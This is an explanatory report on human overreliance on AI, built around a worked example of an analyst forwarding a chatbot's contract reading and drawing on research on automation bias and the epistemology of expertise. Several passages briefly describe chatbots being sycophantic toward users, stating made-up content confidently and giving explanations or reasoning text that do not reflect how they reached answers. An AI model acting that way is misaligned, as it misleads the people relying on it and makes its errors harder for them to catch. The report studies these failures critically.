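# Overreliance on AI as a false transfer of cognitive power, and how to tell it from other dependence

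## What overreliance means and what is said to be transferred

Overreliance on AI means depending on an AI system for more than it can do at a given task. Psychologists and engineers were studying the same behaviour in pilots and plant operators in the 1990s, before today's chatbots came into wide use around 2022. The subject now includes anyone who lets a large language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it) draft, diagnose, calculate or advise.

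In an ordinary office case, a manager asks a junior analyst whether a supply contract allows early termination. The analyst pastes the contract into a chatbot, which replies fluently that either side may end the contract on ninety days' notice and cites a clause number. She forwards the answer to her manager.

When the analyst forwards the chatbot's answer, she relies on it, because her use of it affects what she and her manager conclude and do. *Reliance* is a behaviour, whereas *trust* is an attitude. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The analyst could trust the chatbot and still read the contract herself because her manager insists on it. She could also distrust it and forward the answer anyway because she is short of time.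 Even people's reports of their own reliance only loosely match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Now suppose a schedule at the back of the contract suspends the right to terminate for the first three years, and the contract is in its second. The analyst has passed on a wrong answer from the chatbot, which is *overreliance*. *Underreliance* is the opposite failure, in which the chatbot reads the contract correctly but she dismisses its answer because it comes from a machine, and her own guess is worse. *Appropriate reliance* means using the AI when it helps and not otherwise, either because she can tell when it does or because she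 has good grounds for a general policy. She might have such grounds if the company's lawyers had compared the chatbot's readings with their own on a hundred similar contracts.

### From autopilots to chatbots

The distinction between relying too much and too little on automation goes back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse was their word for overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or to decide badly. Disuse meant neglecting a system that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without regard for the people left to operate it. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so a manager who tells every analyst to use the chatbot and leaves no time for checking is partly responsible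 for any overreliance that results.

Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See describe misuse as something people do inadvertently, by violating an assumption on which the automation depends, which suggests that a mistaken belief is part of the problem.

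Research on aviation also produced the term *automation bias*. Mosier and colleagues define it as people using automated cues as a shortcut in place of watchful searching and thinking, a definition quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring. This leads to two kinds of error. The analyst makes an error of commission when she follows the wrong advice about ninety days. She would make an error of omission if the contract also contained a termination fee and she never looked for one because the chatbot didn't mention it. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act now requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be enabled to stay aware of the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output, which it calls automation bias.

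*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, says that overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. Microsoft's follow-up on generative AI, *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), classes both overreliance and underreliance as inappropriate reliance. The May 2026 revision of *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance more fully as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, by "accepting incorrect outputs or inappropriately delegating decisions". The paper credits this two-part form to earlier work by Kim and colleagues.

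One half of that definition can apply without the other. Whether the contract allows termination is a factual question, and a chatbot may be a reasonable place to start. If the analyst accepts a wrong answer, the fault is in accepting it. But suppose she asks whether the company *should* terminate, knowing that the supplier is a small firm that might not survive it, and sends the recommendation on as settled. Even if every sentence in the reply is true, she may be at fault for handing over a decision that somebody at the company should have made. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices and ethical judgments often have no benchmark for a correct answer, which makes overreliance harder to detect in those cases and possibly more consequential.

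Researchers have studied the first half of this definition much more, probably because they can score it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which leaves out delegation. They also conclude that the field still lacks a unified notion of appropriate reliance. The two-part definition is a good working one, but it is not a settled standard, and it does not specify which delegations are undesirable.

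### Three false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues find that definitions from different disciplines agree that overreliance is usually unintentional, produces measurable failures of judgment or oversight, and arises from misaligned trust or expectations between user and system. Users can have mistaken expectations of themselves as well as of the system.

*Cognitive power* here means the ability to do a piece of mental work reliably, whether that is knowing, reasoning, judging, checking or deciding. When the analyst pastes the contract into the chatbot, she hands over the work, but her ability to read contracts and the chatbot's are both the same as they were a minute earlier. A *false transfer* occurs when she hands over the work with a mistaken belief about who now has the ability to do it or to check it. She might hold any of three such beliefs.

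The most familiar is "the system can do this". The analyst assumes that a chatbot which writes like a lawyer can find the schedule that overrides the main clause, and in this case it cannot. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way this assumption forms. Models often give plausible but incorrect or unfaithful explanations of their answers, which can lead users to believe that the model has the relevant expertise. The danger is greatest when users lack the knowledge to test the explanation, but professional training does not fully protect them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up.

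The second belief, "I can now do this", can be false even when the chatbot is right. Suppose the contract has no awkward schedule and the ninety-day answer is correct. The manager thanks the analyst for her careful reading, and the analyst comes to think of it as her own. The next week she agrees to explain the company's termination rights to the supplier in a meeting where she won't have the chatbot. There she finds that she cannot say why the clause applies, because the chatbot had the ability to work that out and she never acquired it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggest as a theoretical proposition that users "may also come to believe that AI reasoning is their own". Their main measures were whether participants consulted the AI, followed it, answered correctly and felt confident, and none of these directly shows whether participants thought the reasoning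 was theirs or the AI's.

A more cautious analyst might make neither mistake. She knows that chatbots make errors and claims no expertise in contracts, but she forwards the answer because she believes "I could still check this or do it without the system". She may be wrong on either count. She may never have learned how schedules interact with main clauses, or she may have lost the skill over two years of pasting contracts into a chatbot.

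Evidence from medicine suggests that even professionals find it hard to notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Anyone who relied on the very experienced readers to catch the errors would have been wrong more than half the time. The system was simulated, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The reported results also do not include what the radiologists believed about their own ability to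 check the suggestions.

The beliefs can be true or false independently of one another. A better chatbot makes the belief "the system can do this" true of more contracts, but it doesn't improve the analyst's own understanding. It may also make her checking worse, since Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the errors of more capable systems are harder to detect.

"False transfer of cognitive power" is not an established technical term, and the division into three beliefs is this report's own way of organizing the evidence. The closest published wording is "deeper transfer of agency", which Shaw and Nave use to describe cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that the person adopts the decision as their own "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". An earlier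 paper, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), suggested that clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence may be transferring responsibility for the decision to the machine.

These phrases name different things. Agency, in Shaw and Nave's sense, actually moves, because the AI's answer replaces the person's own judgment, whether or not the person notices. A clinician may believe that responsibility has moved to the AI, while the hospital and the courts still hold the clinician responsible. A false transfer, as meant here, concerns ability, and what is false is the person's belief about that ability.

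### Why beliefs count as well as errors

Whether the analyst forwards a right or wrong answer depends partly on luck, so counting her mistakes, though simpler, is not a reliable way to tell whether she has over-relied.

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) prefer to judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever party, human or AI, they could expect to do better, rather than by the outcome. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging reliance by outcome would make the same decision appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart at the time.

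*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) makes the same point with arithmetic. In its simulation, agents repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting its answer is still the best choice given the effort of checking. An agent who knows all this accepts every time. The overreliance score adds half a point for relying on a partly right answer and a full point for relying on a wrong one, so the agent's expected score is 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. Its regret, meaning the value it loses by not choosing the best option, is zero, because the best policy here includes accepting some errors.

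Whether the analyst's answer is right does not settle whether she was mistaken about the chatbot. Suppose she pasted in only the main body of the contract, assuming that the chatbot would somehow know about any schedules, and there turned out to be none. Her answer was right despite her false belief, but the next contract may well have a schedule. Suppose instead that she relied on the lawyers' comparison, which found that the chatbot had misread two contracts in a hundred, and it then misread hers. She forwarded an error, but she was not mistaken about what the system could do. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that for open-ended tasks researchers should call it overreliance when someone relies on a model and does not achieve the desired outcome. That definition is practical where no answer key exists, but applied to a single case it would classify the second example as overreliance and not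 the first.

Judging overreliance by belief also has drawbacks. The analyst who forwards the answer at ten to six, knowing that it may be wrong and that she could not defend it, holds none of the three false beliefs. On the standard definition she has over-relied if the answer is wrong, but she is better described as careless. Telling her that chatbots make mistakes would not help, because she already knows. Beliefs are also harder to observe than errors. From one forwarded mistake, her manager can infer very little about what she thought the chatbot or she herself could do. He would have much better grounds for saying that she was mistaken about her ability to check if, over a year, she had insisted that she checked every answer and had forwarded wrong ones as readily as right ones.

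## How handing over a task produces a false belief about who can do it

An analyst who has insisted for a year that she checks every answer probably developed her false belief about herself over time, perhaps through a series of ordinary steps that each seemed reasonable. The evidence for those steps comes from separate studies, none of which followed the same people through all of them, so the sequence is inferred.

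### From a finished answer to a false belief

The false belief starts when a finished answer arrives. If the analyst had read the contract herself, she might have noticed two clauses that seemed to conflict, felt unsure and slowed down. She misses that moment of doubt when she reads the chatbot's reply instead. Shaw and Nave propose that people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative, and that this weakens the signals of doubt that would ordinarily make them stop and think. A complete answer also looks like the work of something that understood the question, which gives her a first reason to believe that the system can do the task.

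Her manager also learns less about her from the answer than he used to learn from a memo. Koch (2026) observes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that a novice's essay normally reads like one, whereas a novice with AI can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's, because "the competence partially resides in the system". The manager may conclude that his analyst has improved, and she may conclude the same if she has always judged her ability by the work she produces. This is probably the main source of the belief "I can now do this".

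Koch calls the result metacognitive decoupling (metacognition is a person's monitoring of their own thinking). In this model, output improves much more than understanding does, but people's view of their own ability rises roughly in step with output. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, therefore stagnates or gets worse. Suppose the analyst's memos go from 5 to 9 on a ten-point scale while her understanding goes from 5 to 5.5. If she credits herself with the whole improvement, she rates herself at 9, which is 3.5 points too high. Koch expects a smaller gap in people who have some independent sign of their competence, such as expertise or outside feedback. The model is one researcher's synthesis and relies heavily on two experiments with logic questions, so it is better treated as a hypothesis with some support than as a finding.

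The analyst can't easily tell whether the answer is accurate, so she is likely to judge it by its fluency, length and speed. Koch cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. A long, confident reply can therefore strengthen the analyst's belief that she can now do the task, as well as her belief that the system can. However, Koch also reports work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's self-monitoring when they showed where human and machine reasoning differed. There is less evidence about speed. Shaw and Nave list it among the things that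 make output persuasive, but they did not vary it.

Then there is the cost of checking. Asking takes the analyst a minute, and reading the contract properly takes an hour. A sensible rule would be to check whenever

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that her check would catch the error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of checking. Say that an hour of her time costs £40, a wrong answer would cost the company £5,000, and she would catch nine errors in ten. If she thinks the chatbot gets one contract in 200 wrong, a check is worth 0.005 × 0.9 × £5,000 = £22.50, and she skips it. If it really gets one in 20 wrong, the check is worth £225. Her reasoning is sound, but "the system can do this" has put the wrong number into it.

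Overestimating *d*, her ability to catch errors, would make each check too reassuring, though it would not make her check less. If the true error rate is still one in 20 and she catches only two errors in ten, the remaining risk after a check that finds nothing is about 4%, but she thinks it is about 0.5%. The possibility of checking can also reassure people who don't check, and the belief that they could check is easy to keep because they seldom have to act on it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites earlier research in which users thought made-up answers were manageable because they could always look things up. It also cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking, which is far more than anyone will look up.

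After the analyst accepts the answer, nobody finds out whether the company can leave on ninety days' notice until it tries to, perhaps years later. Her manager thanks her for the memo the same afternoon, and she can easily mistake that for feedback on her reading. Without feedback on the reading itself, all three false beliefs are more likely to persist. Feedback does seem to help. When Shaw and Nave combined immediate feedback with a small payment for each right answer, participants rejected the AI's wrong answers about twice as often. Because the two were combined, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to feedback.

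Over the following months, the analyst trusts the system more and practises less. The evidence on trust is mostly indirect. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.334), but the trust may have led to the use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour, so a run of right answers in the first week could matter a good deal. Dratsch and colleagues relied on something like this when they made the first ten mammogram suggestions correct. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that AI improves the joint result while weakening what the person can do alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a loop in which people who lose skill also become worse at judging when to trust the system. The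 analyst may have been right when she first thought "I could still check this", but she would have no way of noticing in her daily work when that stopped being true.

### Causes in the model, the product and the user

Two analysts could use the same chatbot for a year, and only one might form these beliefs. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes into the model, the product built around it and the user. They connect these causes to three judgments people make when deciding whether to rely on a model: how likely the model is to be right, how likely they themselves are to be right, and what is at stake. The model mainly affects the first judgment. Product design affects how people judge the model and the stakes, and user characteristics affect how they judge themselves and the stakes.

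Confident wording is the simplest cause in the model. Language models state fabricated content in the same assured tone as facts, often with the citations and structure that people associate with experts, so users can't detect errors by tone. Another cause is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. If the analyst asks "we can get out on ninety days' notice, can't we?" and the chatbot agrees, she may take its reply as independent support for her own reading, which strengthens her belief that she can now do the task. Human-like language may also lead people to credit a system with competence it lacks. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a study where people attributed knowledge or intelligence to an AI and relied on it more, the attribution may not have caused the reliance.

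The analyst's chatbot gives her no sign of how likely its answer is to be wrong. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, such signs affect how much people rely on a system, and reliable ones are harder to compute for language models than for older systems that predicted a single label. A tool that only sorted contracts into "can terminate" and "cannot terminate" could show 60% confidence beside its verdict, but a paragraph of advice may contain six claims, each with its own chance of being wrong. Products also usually lack *friction*, which is anything that slows the user down between reading an answer and using it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that smooth interfaces, like employers who treat AI as authoritative, give people the impression that oversight is unnecessary or impossible.

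Evidence that time pressure makes users overrely on AI is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings as inconsistent and perhaps dependent on the task. Shaw and Nave's participants got more questions wrong under a 30-second limit, but those who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it (72.3% against 74.6%). Overreliance has a clearer link to low *need for cognition*, meaning little enjoyment of effortful thinking. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a high need for cognition consulted the AI less often and did not reliably reject more of its wrong answers when they did consult it.

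Users also expect success on one task to carry over to another. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to predict how a language model will do in one area from its successes and failures in another. The inference is often reasonable for a human colleague, since someone who summarises a hundred emails without a mistake probably reads contracts carefully too. An analyst who reasons this way about a chatbot concludes that it can review contracts from evidence that it can summarise emails.

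### Does a warm manner make people check less?

Yazan and colleagues tested one of these causes experimentally. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot throughout and others a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

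People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (*p* = .030). The coefficient was 0.72, which is roughly double the odds of agreeing. For right answers it was almost as large, at 0.66, and only just missed significance (*p* = .057). For all answers together it was 0.47 (*p* = .077). Warmth may modestly increase agreement whether the chatbot is right or wrong, or the effect may be partly chance. The results therefore don't fully support the researchers' inference that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when it is wrong and other sources contradict it. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked. The difference in warmth was also small, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot at 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.66 for the warm one.

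Whether participants checked depended far more on who they were. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened sources other than AI for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult those sources. One of them explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But the researchers measured trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how it went. These proportions may not hold for people in general, because most of those who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

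Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers had picked each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results, so a participant who searched could easily find the chatbot's mistake repeated on a website. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt the belief "I could still check this", because a conscientious check can fail when the other sources contain the same error. It is weaker evidence about checks against something more authoritative, such as the contract itself.

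### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave's *Tri-System Theory* gives a more general account of what happens when people consult AI. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, a division Daniel Kahneman made widely known. Shaw and Nave add System 3, the reasoning that an AI system carries out outside the brain, which they define as automated, data-driven and responsive to its user. Without AI, a person starts with an intuition and begins to deliberate if they notice a conflict or feel uncertain, but AI makes other routes possible.

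| Route | Path to the answer | What the analyst might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | She recalls that such contracts usually allow ninety days and says so. |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | She notices a reference to a schedule and reads it. |
| Cognitive offloading | System 1 or 2, then System 3, then System 1 or 2 | She has the chatbot list every clause on termination and works out the answer herself. |
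| Cognitive surrender | A little System 1, then System 3, then perhaps System 1 again | She glances at the question, asks the chatbot and adopts its reply as her answer. |
| Autopilot | System 3 alone | She pastes in her manager's email unread and sends back the result. |

People can also combine routes. They may verify an answer before adopting it, or reject it and find their reasons afterwards. Repeated use may also change their intuitions, so the analyst's first guess about a contract comes to resemble what the chatbot usually tells her.

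For Shaw and Nave, automation bias concerns particular errors of commission or omission, while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the system, in which the user stops deliberating altogether. They add that surrender can be rational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Suppose an analyst knows that the chatbot outperforms her on such contracts and that she couldn't redo the work. If she adopts its answer without thought, she has surrendered without believing anything false.

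Surrender is hard to distinguish from offloading. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender and rejecting it for the right answer as offloading. By that rule, someone who carefully worked through the AI's explanation and was persuaded has surrendered. The measure identifies people who followed wrong advice, which is one of the errors researchers already called automation bias, but it does not show whether they stopped deliberating.

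### One mechanism or several

Three older explanations can account for much of the same behaviour, which makes Tri-System Theory less convincing as a general mechanism. It helps to ask what each explanation predicts that the others do not.

If the problem is *miscalibrated trust*, people follow wrong answers because they overestimate how often the system is right. Telling them its true accuracy should then stop the overreliance, even if the interface and the effort of checking stay the same. Shaw and Nave designed their feedback experiment partly to test this idea. Participants who learned after each question whether they had been right still followed more than half of the wrong AI answers they had asked for. This counts against miscalibrated trust as the whole explanation, although seven questions gave participants little chance to learn how inaccurate the AI was. *What is Wrong With Automation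 Bias?* describes a case from the 2003 Iraq War, in which operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators can hardly have believed without reservation that the system could identify threats, but they may still have believed that the classification in front of them was right, so the case is suggestive rather than decisive.

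*Economy of effort* predicts instead that people will check more as the stakes rise and less as checking takes more effort, and that they may knowingly let some errors through. Biswas's simulated agents did this with entirely accurate beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues call such explanations resource-rational, meaning that people make good use of limited time and attention. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they were paid, which fits this explanation as far as the effect of payment can be separated from that of feedback. The large groups who always or never checked in Yazan and colleagues' study fit less well, because someone weighing up each question should check some and skip others. But a fixed habit also saves effort, and participants did check other sources more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. People can also economise sensibly given a false belief,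 as the analyst did when she skipped a check worth £225 because she thought it was worth £22.50.

If surrender is automation bias under a new name, people should make the same errors, of both commission and omission, with systems that hold no conversation and give no reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both kinds of error in aviation and task monitoring with automation that contained no AI. It also reports that people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system's judgment better than their own. Automation bias may therefore be a name for a pattern with several causes, in which case calling surrender automation bias would not identify its mechanism.

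A better test would record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts only cases where someone starts with a correct judgment and abandons it for the system's wrong one. If people are surrendering in Shaw and Nave's sense, they should often have no judgment to abandon. They should also give shorter justifications, and perhaps mistake the AI's reasoning for their own. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Yazan and colleagues recorded an answer before participants could see the AI's, so their results can't show whether someone gave up a view or never formed one.

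*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival theory and raises two further objections to Tri-System Theory. The first is that nobody surrenders to part of their own mind, so an AI to which people surrender cannot be a third system of the mind. This is mostly an objection to the name, since Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the self. The second objection is stronger. Tri-System Theory starts with a person who has a question and decides whether to ask an AI, but search engines and feeds now select and rank information before anyone has a question. The paper calls this layer *System 0* and gives the AI summaries in Google Search as an example. If the analyst checks the chatbot's answer by searching, and an AI system has already chosen what she sees first, her belief that "I could still check this" may be false for a reason unrelated to her skill.

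On current evidence, these false beliefs probably arise through several mechanisms rather than one. Overestimating the chatbot's accuracy can explain why the analyst believes the system can do the task, but not why she credits herself with its correct answer. Neither mistake explains why she fails to notice that she has stopped using a skill.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also doubt that the behaviour has much to do with AI. They regard surrender as ordinary deference, like a patient's to a doctor, and expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce the same results, though they did not test this. They also cite work by Glickman and Sharot in which AI amplified people's biases more than other humans did, which is hard to reconcile with their expectation.

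## Compare the case with relying on a human expert

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues suspect that people follow a chatbot the way patients follow a doctor. Yet hardly anyone accuses a patient of overreliance for taking a doctor's word. Philosophers who study knowledge have explained why it can be reasonable for the patient to do so, and their explanation also shows what a chatbot user would need for the same kind of trust to be reasonable.

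### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He could look into a few of these beliefs but not all, because there is too much evidence and much of it makes sense only after long training. He argues that a person B can still rationally believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are about whether A has made the necessary inquiry and knows what she is talking about, and they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself.

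On Hardwig's account, a person who relies on an expert may be unable to carry out the expert's inquiry, judge its merits or even understand it. Hardwig calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself romantic, and says that anyone who followed it consistently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree has a hard problem, but he should not solve it by reading up on his condition and diagnosing himself. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

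If Hardwig is right, reliance isn't wrong merely because people don't check for themselves. The analyst who forwards the chatbot's answer without opening the contract may be as reasonable as the physicists if she has good reason to believe that the chatbot reads such contracts reliably, such as the company lawyers' comparison on a hundred similar contracts. If she believes the chatbot only because it writes like a lawyer, she lacks good reason even when the answer is right.

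Hardwig also requires the chain of authority to end with somebody who has the evidence. A patient's chain might run from his doctor to a cardiologist to the researchers who ran a trial. If a chatbot links to the trial, its user can follow the chain to the end. When it gives no source, the user may have only test results showing that its answers are usually right. Those results can be good reasons to believe the chatbot, but perhaps nobody in the chain has looked into the particular question.

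### How a layperson can choose an expert

Hardwig thinks that a layman who questions experts will catch only the more obvious quacks. Goldman is more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. A chatbot's user can look for the same kinds of evidence, but most of them are less useful for judging a chatbot than for judging a human expert.

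A novice usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are *esoteric*: only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. But the novice can watch two experts argue. If one always has an answer to the other's objections and the other never does, Goldman counts this as some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quickness and smoothness, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can display without any expertise. A chatbot is quick and smooth even when it is wrong, so neither quality is much evidence that its answer is right.

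Asking a chatbot for its reasons also helps less than asking a person. Many models now generate a *chain of thought*, intermediate text resembling step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and notes that users often see only a summary of it. The analyst would do better to check what she can without legal training, such as whether the clause the chatbot cites exists.

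Suppose she asks a second chatbot, and it also says that the company can leave on ninety days' notice. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely the second chatbot was to agree if the first was wrong. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If *H* is the claim, and *X* and *Y* are the first and second sources' endorsements of it, then

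odds on *H* after both = prior odds × P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

If the analyst starts with even odds and the first chatbot is right nine times in ten on such yes-or-no questions, its answer brings the odds to 9 to 1. Agreement from a second chatbot that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would raise them to 81 to 1. But if the second agrees with the first 95% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so they stay at 9 to 1.

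Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He adds that experts who never influence each other can still share a mistake because they learned from the same people. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may well overlap. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. But the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers in advance, so another AI system was less likely to repeat them than to repeat a mistake that models commonly make.

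Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a test score, but a good score on exam questions may not show how well the chatbot will answer the user's question, just as success with emails does not show how well it will handle contracts. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that very few of the studies claiming AI outperforms clinicians had a design that could support the claim. Those studies mostly tested older systems trained for a single task, so the review does not show how accurate current chatbots are.

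Evidence about interests is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) lists freedom from social and economic pressure as an attraction of AI advice. That may hold for a system that reads scans in a hospital, but the company behind a chatbot wants people to keep using it, and training that rewards answers people like can make a model sycophantic. A patient who knows that a surgeon earns more by operating can take that into account, but sycophancy is harder to correct for because the direction of the bias changes with what the user seems to want.

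Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answers can still judge her record, because claims that only an expert can assess today may become obvious to everyone later. For example, few people can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish, whose owner soon learns how far to trust its predictions.

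Some chatbot users get feedback of this kind, for example when they run a program it wrote, while the analyst may wait years for hers. Even a good record may not predict how well a chatbot will answer the next question. Lange cites 2023 research in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options, which would rarely change the answer of a person who knew the subject. Newer models may be more consistent, but when a company replaces a model, the old one's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

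### What institutions add

Most patients apply few of these tests to their doctors, and they don't need to, because other people have already applied several for them.

| Safeguard | For a doctor's patient | For the user of a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Examiners test her before she may practise, and a board can take away her licence. | Regulators clear some medical AI products for particular uses, but a general chatbot usually has no such clearance. |
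| Liability | He can sue her or her hospital, which gives both a reason to be careful. | He may be able to sue the company, but the law on who pays for a chatbot's mistake is less settled. |
| Peer correction | Colleagues review cases, give second opinions and publish corrections. | Researchers test models and developers release improved ones, but nobody normally reviews his conversation. |
| Referral | She can pass him and his notes to a specialist, who takes over his care. | It can advise him to see a doctor, but he has to arrange it. |

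Institutions can fail too. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health professions, whose members had plenty of credentials but, in Dawes's view, much less real expertise.

When a hospital uses an AI system, the hospital's safeguards can also cover the system's output, since the radiologist who signs the report has a licence and can be sued. But this protects the patient only from the errors the radiologist notices, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment often missed the system's errors.

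### A doctor and a chatbot with the same score

Suppose a man with an irregular heartbeat wants to know whether he needs treatment. His doctor and a chatbot each answered 90% of 1,000 written test cases correctly. He follows the doctor's advice, then follows the chatbot's on a similar question the next year.

The patient has good grounds for believing the doctor even without her test score. She has a licence, she has examined him, she will see him again in six months, and she can send him to a cardiologist. His only ground for believing the chatbot is its score on cases that somebody else wrote up. Suppose that one patient in five leaves out something important when describing his own case, such as a relative's sudden death, and that the chatbot is then right only half the time. Its accuracy for patients who describe their own cases is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The doctor might keep her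 90% accuracy by asking about the patient's family. A chatbot might ask too, but a test on complete write-ups would not show whether it does.

Even if the doctor and the chatbot were both right 90% of the time in practice, their errors might have different consequences. Suppose follow-up visits and colleagues catch half the doctor's errors before they do any harm. Then 5% of her patients are left with an error that nobody catches in time. If nobody follows up the chatbot's answers, the figure is 10%, and the chatbot would have to be right 95% of the time to match her.

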